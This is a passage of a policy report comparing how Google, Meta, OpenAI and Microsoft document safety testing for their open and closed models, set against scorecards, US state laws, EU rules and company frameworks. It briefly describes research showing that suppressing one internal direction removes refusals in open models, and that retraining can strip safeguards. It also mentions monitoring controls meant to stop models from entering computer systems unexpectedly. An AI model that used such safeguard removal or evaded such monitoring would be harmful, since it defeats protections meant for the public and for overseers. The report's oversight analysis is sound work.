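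Even with the change, the scheme would miss most of the open models compared here. gpt-oss, Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and the Phi models are well below the proposed standard. Muse Spark Open comes closest, but it may not reach it either, since its predecessor, Muse Spark 1.1, was far behind GPT-5.5 on one hard hacking test.

The scheme's focus on cybersecurity is another limitation. The outside reviewers' most important questions about gpt-oss were about biology, and OpenAI's retraining also produced its clearest gains there. A government test of hacking ability wouldn't have covered biology, though officials could choose to test more widely.

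Government testing may not tell the public much either. The June order classifies the process for measuring advanced hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Classifying the test questions is reasonable, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train for the test. Keeping the list of covered models secret is much harder to justify, because without it, someone reading an open model's safety document can't tell whether the government tested the model and found nothing or never tested it.

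### The December deadline for auditors

Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. Microsoft is not among them, so the deadline doesn't apply to its Phi or MAI models.

Six AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, quotes the White House as saying that each company would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety".

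By the same date, the companies must announce how they will introduce controls that monitor whether models behave as intended. One stated purpose is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have an independent committee of their boards review compliance by then.

The companies have so far promised only to hire auditors, who could provide the compliance audits that none of the models in the table had. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The published deadlines don't include one for releasing the findings either, so the findings might reach only the companies' boards. An audit's value will also depend on whether the auditor can see internal test results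 and talk to staff, and on whether the auditor checks the company's compliance with the accord alone or with the company's full safety framework.

The White House statement, as Reuters reported it, doesn't mention open models. The commitment to hire an auditor could still cover them, because it applies to a company and to "model safety" in general, whereas the August testing scheme explicitly covered only closed models. Leaving them out would also be strange, since Mitchell calls Nvidia a top US developer of open-weight models and Meta released Muse Spark Open only two weeks after the accord.

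The promised controls suit closed models better, since a company can't monitor downloaded copies. For an open model, an auditor would have to concentrate on what happened before release. It could ask whether the developer tested a retrained version, compared the results with its thresholds, and got the approvals its framework requires. Google's auditor, for example, could establish which evaluations Gemma 4 actually shared with Gemini. Meta's auditor could find out how the company decided Muse Spark Open was safe to release, after rating the previous version "high risk" without safeguards.

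## What surveys and scorecards of model documentation measure

Reading safety documents side by side is slow and covers only a few models. Several groups have instead scored dozens or hundreds of documents by searching for words or by having language models or a panel of experts grade the text. Most of these projects weren't designed to compare a company's open and closed models, so they can't show whether it documents the open ones less well. Their scoring criteria also differ a good deal.

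### Counting safety words

One of the largest surveys covers only open models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 498 (99.6 percent) had a model card, 425 stated a licence, and 376 (75.2 percent) had what the paper calls safety-specific fields. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model.

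To find out which risks the cards covered, the researchers searched for words under 12 headings based on a risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Documentation for 288 models included at least one word listed under information security. The count was 256 models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 183 for bias.

Among the 500 models, downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the number of safety words on a model's card (R squared below 0.01 across several regressions). All 500 were very popular, so the result doesn't show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones.

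The developer seemed to matter much more. Cards from Meta and Google contained more safety words than those for Alibaba's Qwen models, and when the researchers grouped cards by text similarity, many groups matched developers. Part of this pattern may come from companies reusing text. For example, the sample included 17 Gemma models, and if their cards were built on one template, they should count as closer to one observation than to 17.

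A word search can't distinguish a claim from a result. Suppose a card contains the sentence "Before release we tested the model for biological misuse and found no significant concern." The word "biological" is on the weapons list, so the card counts as covering weapons, although it gives no result. Another card might contain the sentence "The model scored 38 percent on our virology test." That is a result, but none of its words are on the list, so a card with nothing else on the subject would count as not covering weapons.

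The lists also contain some ordinary words. "Capabilities" is on both the weapons and the information security lists, and "availability" is on the information security list. A card with the sentence "The model's capabilities include translation" therefore counts towards both, which may help explain why these two headings ranked highest. Google released Gemma 4 too late for the sample. Its card reports no weapons tests, but it would also count as covering weapons because it mentions "dangerous content".

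A word search is most informative when it finds nothing, because with lists this broad, a card with no matches probably contains very little about safety. Finding out whether a developer ran a particular test requires reading the documents, as Paskov and colleagues did for open models. Chae and colleagues themselves criticize many safety sections for only warning that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing what the developer tested.

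### Adding everything into one score

In the AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues tried to measure how much detail model documentation gives on each subject. Their software searches the web for what a developer has published about a model, including blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then grade the coverage of each subject as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority grade is used. Scoring 50 models cost less than three dollars, but the paper does not report checking the grades against those of human readers.

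The final score is a weighted total out of 100. Safety evaluation counts for 25 points, critical risks for 20, and training data and basic model details for 15 each. Within critical risks, weapons and cyberattacks are worth 5 points each, manipulation and child safety 4 each, and privacy 2. A description of the model's architecture is worth 4 points, one fewer than all reporting on weapons.

With these weights, a document can score high despite serious omissions. One with nothing on weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or deception would lose 18 points and could still score 82 percent. Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Anthropic scored about 80 percent. The paper's text gives no score for Google or OpenAI. Meta's newest model at the time was Llama 4, whose card gave no results for severe risks.

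The Atlas is more useful for individual subjects. The 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deception, which makes it one of the least documented subjects. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

The paper averages all of a provider's models together, although its sample included open and closed models and the pipeline could have been used to compare them within each company. Such a comparison would require care, because something a developer wrote about a closed model might turn up in the web search and be counted toward a related open model.

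### One flagship per company

The best-known scorecards rate companies, usually by their strongest model. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index about twice a year. One of its indicators tracks how companies test for dangerous capabilities. The July 2025 version, *Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, compared seven companies using one main model each, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4. For each model, it summarised what the developer reported on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, and scheming or misalignment.

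The Future of Life Institute updated the comparison later that year, replacing o3 with GPT-5 and keeping Llama 4 as Meta's entry. The update did not include gpt-oss or any Gemma model. The comparison showed that Meta had published much less about its open flagship than Google and OpenAI had about their closed ones, but not whether openness was the reason, because the open and closed models came from different companies.

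The latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) appeared in July and covers nine companies. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June on 37 indicators. Each expert could choose how to weight the indicators within an area. Microsoft is not in the index, which mainly selects companies with the most capable models.

| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall |
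|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |

The institute defines the risk assessment area as covering companies' "current flagship models". By that definition, Google isn't marked down for leaving weapons tests out of Gemma 4's documents, and OpenAI gets no credit for its retraining study of gpt-oss. A company could improve its grade by moving staff from reports on its open models to reports on its flagship.

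Changes in a company's grade are also hard to interpret when its flagship changes from open to closed. Meta's grade rose from a D to a D+ between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, after the closed Muse Spark replaced the open Llama 4 as its best model. The rise may reflect better practice at Meta, but part of it could come from the difference between Llama 4's thin card and Muse Spark's long report.

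xAI was rated very differently in the index and the Atlas. The experts gave it a D in winter 2025 and an F the following summer, although the Atlas had placed it among the top providers. The Atlas scores how complete a company's documentation is, while the experts also considered its governance, its record on incidents and its plans for extreme risks. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety work, because it relies mainly on what companies disclose.

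Another ranking, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies in its latest edition (2025). IBM came first with 95 out of 100. The average was 41, which was 17 points lower than the year before. The researchers had made several criteria stricter, so the lower average doesn't necessarily mean that companies disclosed less.

This index covers much more than safety. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* gives Google a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can opt out. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point for disclosing how it acquires training data, and cites as evidence a general sentence from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, both closed models. Like the AI Safety Index, this index can rank Google against OpenAI, but it can't compare gpt-oss with o3.

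Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a newer collection from autumn 2026, comes closer to a comparison within one company. It summarises the documents for 28 models on a website styled as trading cards. Meta's three entries are Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Spark 1.3, so a reader can compare a small open model with two larger ones that were closed at release. Google's two entries are both Gemini models, and OpenAI's nine are all closed. The collection omits OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, and age doesn't explain the omission, since it includes GPT-5 and the older o3. Microsoft has no entry.

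### A scorecard with both kinds of model

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has scored open and closed models from the same companies. It scores the public summaries of training data that EU law requires, so the results are not direct evidence of safety testing. They do show what a scorecard can reveal when it covers more than a company's flagship model.

The method comes from *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). According to the AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology*, graders check a summary against up to 242 questions, each with a weight from 1 to 25. The transparency score measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and the usefulness score measures whether people such as copyright holders can find, understand and act on it. Graders assume a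 statement is correct unless something in the summary contradicts it, so a false but internally consistent summary could score well.

The AI Accountability Lab had scored 64 summaries when it compiled its *Overview of Quality Assessment Findings*. The table lists the transparency score and then the usefulness score, both in percent, for one open and one closed model from each company.

| Company | Open model | Score | Closed model | Score |
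|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemma 4 | 61 / 53 | Gemini 3 Pro | 60 / 53 |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer | 53 / 49 | Muse Spark | 53 / 48 |
| Microsoft | Phi-4 | 32 / 24 | MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 70 / 50 |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | No summary found | GPT-6 Astra | 66 / 47 |

Google's scores are so close because the two summaries are nearly identical. In its notes on Gemma 4, the AI Accountability Lab found that the summary "differs only minimally" from the one for Gemini 3 Pro. On public data sources, both scored 6 percent for transparency and zero for usefulness. The form requires a list of large public datasets, but Google wrote only that its data came from "various sectors such as educational, government, legal, and research sectors".

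Meta's two summaries also have identical scores in most sections. Both scored 15 overall and zero on synthetic data, the section that covers text produced by other models. This gap matters more for Glimmer, because Meta trained it on a larger model's outputs.

Equal scores can therefore mean that a company documented both models equally carefully or that it copied the text. Copying matters if the models' training differed. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised Google for using one document for a whole family of models despite significant differences between them.

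Microsoft's open model, Phi-4, scored much lower than the company's closed MAI model, but openness may not be the reason. Another Phi model, Phi-4 Reasoning Vision 15B, scored 63 and 39. The two Phi models differ by 31 points in transparency, nearly as much as the 38 points between Phi-4 and the MAI model.

The AI Accountability Lab's *MAI-Image-2* (2026) gave one of Microsoft's closed image generators 70 for transparency and 46 for usefulness. The model scored higher than Gemma 4 on transparency but lower on usefulness, mainly because it did badly on accessibility, which includes whether links lead to relevant information. The two models do different jobs and come from different companies, so this comparison provides no evidence about openness.

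Letter grades exaggerate small differences. In August 2026, Gemma 4's transparency score was 59.5, which earned a C. The lab later revised the score to 61, just above the boundary for a C+.

Missing summaries don't follow a simple pattern of open versus closed models either. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 46 models that, on a preliminary analysis, should have a summary but don't seem to. The list includes both OpenAI's open gpt-oss and its closed GPT-5.6 Sol. It also includes 14 Google models, only one of them from the open Gemma family.

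Several of the highest scores in the overview went to organisations that release open models, including the Swiss AI Initiative and Hugging Face. An average across all open models could therefore make openness look like a cause of good documentation, even though Google and Meta each scored about the same for their open and closed models, and Microsoft's open model, Phi-4, scored much lower than its closed one. Researchers have to compare models from the same company to learn how openness affects documentation there.

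### Pages and words

Length is the easiest thing to measure, and it is somewhat informative. The 158-page report on Muse Spark has far more room for methods and results than the short Muse Glimmer card. But the page counts in the July 2025 version of the Future of Life Institute's indicator show that total length can mislead.

| Document | Total pages | Pages on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (closed) | 31.5 | 16 |
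| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 22 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) | 17 | 8 |
| Llama 4 (open) | 14.5 | 1 |

DeepSeek's report is five pages longer than Google's but has nothing on safety evaluations. Llama 4's card is nearly as long as Google's but has only one page on severe risks. Microsoft's 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1 is more than 100 pages long and gives no results from dangerous-capability tests, whereas Meta's short card for Muse Glimmer has six chemical and biological scores.

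Page counts also depend on layout. Llama 4's card is a web page, and the institute counted the pages it would fill if printed from a browser. Word counts avoid this problem, but they still depend on which version of a card is counted. Free Systems puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words, but OpenAI has revised that card repeatedly.

Researchers should also count pages on model tests separately from pages on safeguards that only a closed service can have, because a combined count would favour closed models.

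### What a study of matched pairs would need

A better study would score matched pairs of open and closed models from the same developer, using everything the developer published about each model. It would save dated copies of these documents, for example from release day and three months later, because developers publish some reports late and change others.

Two people should then score each hazard independently, using a written guide. Ideally they wouldn't know which model was open, but the text usually reveals it. An assistant could help a little by removing names and passages about downloading.

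Some questions apply to only one kind of model. The AI Accountability Lab marks a section as not applicable when a developer had nothing to report in it. A safety study could mark account monitoring this way in an open model's document.

The study needs a separate rule for missing results. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a public record of AI test results, leaves a cell empty if the developer published no score, instead of estimating one. It also links each number to a source and keeps developers' results separate from outsiders'. These rules would, for example, stop a researcher from giving Gemma 4 a cyber score based on Gemini's. The study should also mark text that a developer copied from another model's document.

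The hardest problem is that a developer's open models are usually less capable than its closed ones. One solution is to add a second closed model about as capable as the open one. A study of Google could compare Gemma with a small closed Gemini model as well as with the flagship. Gemma's lower capability would be the likelier explanation for its thin document if the small Gemini model's document were just as thin, but openness would be likelier if that document were much more detailed.

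Four companies are too few for a firm general conclusion, however carefully the researchers score the documents. If openness made no difference and there were no ties, the same kind of model, open or closed, would still have the fuller document at all four companies one time in eight. With six companies, the chance falls to one in 32. Adding more pairs of models from the same four companies would help less than adding companies, because each company tends to reuse its templates and follow the same habits.

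## Why open models get shorter reports

Google and Meta publish much less about the severe risks of their small open models than about those of their closed flagships, while OpenAI documented gpt-oss at length. The shorter reports are partly explained by the fact that nobody requires more. Laws and company policies seldom single out open models, but they mostly apply to models that were trained with enormous amounts of computing or that rival their developer's best, and few open models meet either condition. Companies also have some reasonable arguments for publishing less about open models.

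### What the laws require

Three US states have laws on the most powerful AI models. California enacted the first in September 2025, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York and Illinois used the same core template.

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys such a model. The report must give basic facts, such as supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A model card or system card that contains all this is enough.

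The law defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model, so it applies to open weights as well as closed services. If training Meta's Muse Spark Open took more than 10²⁶ operations, for example, Meta had to publish the summaries by release day. Its promise of a full report "soon" would not have been enough unless the model card already included the summaries.

California law requires less detail than the long flagship reports contain. It requires only summaries about catastrophic risk, so a company could probably comply in a few paragraphs. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars of damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, or loss of control. This definition doesn't cover hate speech or privacy. The law also doesn't require developers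 to test a version that a hostile user has retrained.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have required developers to describe how they test whether someone could misuse or modify a model in ways that raise the risk of critical harm. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) then replaced the text with one very close to California's and removed the provision on modified models. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 and lets the state office in charge consider additional publication requirements.

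Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law takes effect on the same day as New York's and requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. The audit will check compliance with the law's requirements for frontier models, so it could exclude an open model below the threshold.

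The European Union's AI Act covers many more models but requires less public information about safety. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) explains that the Act's duties apply to general-purpose models placed on the market since 2 August 2025, while older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, follow copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

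Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on usage under a free and open licence, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission*. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* adds that the developer can't charge for the model. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the EU presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

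| Rule | Models covered | What the public gets | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Above 10²⁶ operations | Basic facts; summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments from large developers | January 2026 |
| New York | Same | Nearly the same | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Same | The same in machine-readable form; redacted audit reports later | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU, basic duties | General-purpose models, open or closed | Summary of training data | August 2025; August 2027 for older models |
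| EU, systemic risk | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Mostly evidence for regulators, not the public | Same |

The EU exemption for open models does little to explain their short public reports, because the documents it waives are meant for regulators and business customers. Developers of open models must still publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days after the duties took effect, too late to get the extra two years allowed for earlier models, so the apparent lack of a summary is hard to excuse.

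California forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk from frontier models. If Gemma 4 isn't a frontier model, this ban wouldn't cover Google's claim that Gemma 4 undergoes the same evaluations as Gemini. A separate ban on misleading statements about a company's compliance with its own framework might apply to Google's statement about Gemma 4 and the Frontier Safety Framework.

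### Which models cross the thresholds

A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

Google reported that the largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights and was trained on 14 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 27 billion × 14 trillion, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The same formula gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. That matches the figure Meta published.

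| Model | Estimated operations | EU threshold, 10²⁵ | US state threshold, 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Above | Below |

The formula leaves out later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Gemma 3's later training would need more than three times the compute of its main training run to reach the EU threshold, and Llama 3.1's would need about 1.6 times the compute of its main run to reach the US one. Both models also predate the laws.

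Some models use only part of their weights for each token, and for these models the formula counts only the weights used. MAI-Thinking-1 uses 35 billion per token, so Microsoft would have needed about 48 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ in ordinary training, and ten times as many to reach 10²⁶.

Small open models have almost no chance of reaching the US threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. A model with 30 billion weights would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens, 40 times as many as Google used for Gemma 3. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The added models will mostly be larger ones.

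Training compute is easy to define in a law but a poor guide for comparing the abilities of models from different years. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold and scored 49.0 percent on GPQA Diamond. Gemma 4's largest version scored 84.3 percent, but its own training would fall below the threshold unless Google used more than about 54 trillion tokens. California's legislature anticipated part of this problem, noting that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. It told a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year.

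### How to count a distilled model

The estimate becomes much less certain when a developer distils a small model from a larger one, called the teacher. Google trained Gemma 3 this way but didn't disclose the teacher's size. Suppose the teacher had 100 billion weights and took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Using it to process all 14 trillion tokens for Gemma 3's training would take another 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

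| What counts | Total operations | Above the EU threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Training Gemma 3 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also running the teacher | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Also training the teacher | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

California counts compute from the original training run and from any "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This clearly covers further training of an existing model. A distilled model usually starts with new weights, so the definition most naturally excludes the teacher's training, though a court might disagree. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

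New York's 2025 text treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. A training run the size of Gemma 3's would cost about $4.8 million, close to that limit, assuming each processor does 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour. The clause could therefore have covered some of the small open models that are not covered now, but the amended law dropped it.

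Under EU guidelines, the original model's compute also counts towards a distilled or compressed version, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). PPC Land reports in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* that developers must also include the compute they use to generate synthetic data.

Meta's Muse Glimmer may be above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations despite its small size, since Meta distilled it from a larger Muse model. If the larger model exceeded that threshold, the EU would presume that Glimmer poses systemic risk, and Glimmer would lose the open-source exemption.

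Gemma 4 is harder to classify. Google's EU filing, *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), lists the Gemini 3 family as a source of synthetic data but states that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Whether Gemma 4 counts as distilled may depend on how much Google relied on Gemini's outputs, which the filing doesn't disclose.

Developers rarely use a standard form to disclose which other models shaped an open model, so its users can't tell where its safety behaviour came from. Chae and colleagues call this problem "hidden heritage" and propose a safety card that puts a model's ancestry ahead of its performance. The card would also help outsiders estimate which laws apply.

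### The companies' own rules

Google's framework covers a model if its general abilities are close to or above those of other Google models. In the April 2026 version, Google DeepMind says it may also check models that aren't at the frontier, to find out whether they need a full assessment. Google compares each model with its own best, so Gemma can become much more capable and still fall outside the framework, provided that Gemini improves as well. (This version appeared two weeks after Gemma 4, so it shows Google's current policy and not the exact rule it applied at the release.)

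Google acknowledges in the framework that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards. It recommends strong protection against theft for the weights of models that reach a critical capability level, but allows itself to publish those weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. It doesn't explain how it would make that judgement. In the section on disclosure, Google discusses sharing information with governments and other organisations, but doesn't commit to publishing a safety report on each model.

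Meta says its standards apply to all frontier deployments, "whether they're open, controlled API access, or closed models", so it doesn't exempt a model just for being open. Muse Glimmer was exempt because it was less capable.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers frontier models that the company plans to release. It also lists releasing the weights of an existing frontier model as a change that can require a new assessment. OpenAI applied the framework to gpt-oss even though the model was weaker than the company's best closed models at the time. Its stated reason was that it could not add safeguards or withdraw access once the weights were released.

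In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, dated February 2026, Microsoft promises an initial screening of any model that counts as a frontier model under EU, California or New York rules. The screening uses benchmarks in areas such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, and a model that shows frontier abilities gets a deeper assessment. Microsoft says this avoids imposing requirements on less capable models, which its general AI governance programme covers.

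This probably leaves out the Phi models, since one with 14 billion weights would need about 119 trillion training tokens to reach even the EU threshold. It may also explain why Microsoft published no dangerous-capability results for MAI-Thinking-1, if that model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations to train. But Microsoft also says in the framework that it screens its "most advanced" models, and MAI-Thinking-1 seems to qualify regardless of its compute.

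In its framework, Microsoft says little about publishing weights. It says a deployed model may need reassessment if it can be fine-tuned, and it includes fine-tuning among the methods testers should use to bring out a model's full abilities. For high-risk models, it calls for restricted access to the weights and for safeguards that reduce the risk to medium or lower. Monitoring wouldn't work on downloaded copies and users could remove the refusals, so in practice an open release of a high-risk model would be difficult under the framework.

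All these policies grew out of voluntary promises about the strongest models. The White House commitments of July 2023, which all four companies joined, called for public reports only on models more powerful than anything already released. In Seoul in May 2024, Microsoft and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks from frontier AI, which they defined as general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models. Neither agreement excluded models for being open.

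California then wrote the companies' practice into law. Its legislature noted that major developers already had frontier frameworks but did not report consistently enough. Microsoft revised its framework in 2026 and recorded in the change log that it had aligned the scope with the new regulations. Companies and lawmakers have thus adopted each other's focus on the frontier, and neither has set a reporting standard for capable open models somewhat behind it.

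### Weaker models and lighter testing

The Gemma Team used capability to justify reduced testing of Gemma 3, and Meta did much the same for Glimmer. Their argument has four steps:

1. A model can contribute to a catastrophe only if it has certain dangerous abilities.
2. A model that is weaker in general is also weaker in those abilities.
3. The developer tested a stronger model and found it below the danger threshold.
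4. The weaker model is therefore below the threshold too, and the developer can spend its effort on models that might not be.

The third step, that the flagship is below the danger threshold, no longer holds for several flagships. Meta treated Muse Spark as above a danger threshold for at least one hazard, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. A model weaker than one of these could be above or below that threshold.

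The second step is only roughly true. In Meta's tests, Gemma 4 did about as well as the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on virology and molecular biology. A developer may also make a small model unusually good at one thing, such as programming, which would make its general scores a poor guide to its hacking ability.

A developer can answer the first objection by choosing an older model for the comparison. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had already placed below High, and Meta based Glimmer's cyberattack rating on a version of Muse Spark that it had rated "moderate or lower". Answering the second objection takes a few tests of the specific abilities in question, which can require fairly little work. Meta's six chemical and biological scores for Glimmer fit in one small table.

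The argument justifies running fewer tests on a weaker model, but it is a poor reason to publish no results, because readers need some to check that the model is weaker where it matters. It applies equally to small closed models, so it can't justify holding an open model to a lower standard than an equally capable closed one.

### Using the flagship's results

A developer could also argue that its open model resembles its closed one. The two share research, training methods or data, so they probably share strengths and faults. Much of what the developer already learned by studying the closed model in depth should hold for the open one.

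Google's own definitions weaken the argument that results for Gemini also apply to Gemma 4. Under its framework, two versions count as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same original training run. Google told the EU that Gemma 4 is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which makes it a new model by that standard.

Even closely related models can behave differently. Muse Spark's misalignment score, for example, improved greatly from one version to the next. A developer that reuses results from a related model would have to say which version they came from and separate the model's own behaviour from the effect of filters, because people who download the model don't get the filters.

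Borrowed results are more reasonable when the new model is a small change to one that the developer has already tested under harsh conditions. California similarly requires a new report only for a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. OpenAI, for example, reused its gpt-oss worst-case estimate for gpt-oss-safeguard. Both models were open, and gpt-oss had already gone through adversarial fine-tuning, which provides evidence that ordinary tests of a closed flagship don't.

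Borrowing a teacher model's test results is somewhat at odds with leaving out its compute. If an open model is similar enough to its teacher to share its safety results, regulators have more reason to count the teacher's training as well. An open model different enough to count as a separate model needs more tests of its own. A company could correctly reply that compute and behaviour are different things, but it would still need to show how similarly the two models behave.

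### Models without a system around them

An open model's developer can also point out that it has no filters, monitoring or account bans to describe. This justifies leaving out certain chapters, but it can't explain most of the difference in length, because those subjects take up only about a dozen of the more than 90 pages in Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon.

Developers also have new things to report when they release a model without a system around it. Meta published some scores for the closed Muse Spark 1.1 both with and without safeguards. The same comparison would be more useful for an open model because its users have to decide which safeguards to build.

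Developers can reasonably reply that they don't know what others will build. A hospital and a games company need different protections, and no document can cover every product. But a developer could test one typical set-up, such as an assistant that reads web pages, with and without a standard filter, and publish the results.

Licences and usage policies are a weak substitute for a safety report. Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 percent of the 500 most-downloaded open models had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0 or MIT. The researchers argue that these licences, which give broad rights to use and change a model, may override a separate policy against harmful uses. Developers of open models also have no practical way to see most violations. A list of prohibited uses is therefore little evidence of how safe a release is.

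### Leaving tests to outsiders

A defender of short reports could argue that the developer of an open model doesn't need to write as much because the public will learn about the model anyway. People can test an open model, look inside it and publish their results without the developer's permission, even when the developer would have preferred to keep those results private. Customers of a closed model depend much more on what the developer tells them.

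Outside researchers have found important things that the developers' documents lack. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open chat models, including early Gemma models and several Llama ones. In each, refusals depended largely on one pattern of activity inside the model. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but kept nearly all their other abilities. Anyone relying on a table of refusal rates needs to know this, and Google and Meta had not reported such tests for the Gemma and Llama models in the study.

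In a more recent example, Meta tested Gemma 4 on dangerous biology and on instructions hidden in outside content. Google had not published results for either.

Both examples also show the limits of relying on outsiders. The findings came after release, when companies had already adopted the models and people had copied them. No outsider had to test these models, and a less popular one might not be tested.

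Severe risks are the hardest to leave to outsiders. Few groups can judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a weapon, and those that can may have good reasons not to publish the details. Outsiders also can't see the full training data or the developer's internal results. The International AI Safety Report and others describe public scrutiny as a benefit of open weights. For jailbreaks and everyday harms, that scrutiny probably makes up for some of what the developer leaves out. It is much less reliable for biological weapons, where many short reports also give the least information.

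### Weights that nobody can recall

The main argument for longer reports on open models is that mistakes are permanent, because the developer can't recall or repair the copies. A weaker open model can therefore create more expected exposure to a dangerous ability than a closed flagship, even if it is less likely to have one. Suppose, hypothetically, that there is a 10 percent chance that a developer has missed a dangerous ability in its closed flagship, and that it would take two months to find and fix the problem. The expected exposure is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2 months. If the chance is only 1 percent for a weaker open model, but people can misuse copies of it for three years, the expected exposure is 0.01 × 36, or 0.36 months, which is almost twice as much.

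The example assumes that a month of misuse would be equally harmful in both cases. A weaker model would usually do less damage, and better models may make that model irrelevant well before three years have passed. If a model can barely write a coherent page, the chance that it has a dangerous ability is so close to zero that it hardly matters whether its release is permanent. A permanent release increases whatever risk a model has, so the developer still has to measure that risk.

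Developers often argue that similar open models are already available, so one more release adds little risk. Google's and Microsoft's frameworks let the companies take this into account when they decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The argument is reasonable if the developer publishes a comparison with those models, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

California accepts only a narrow version of this reply. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already available to the public in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion just because a rival's model gives the same answers, but it could still argue that its own model doesn't contribute materially to the harm.

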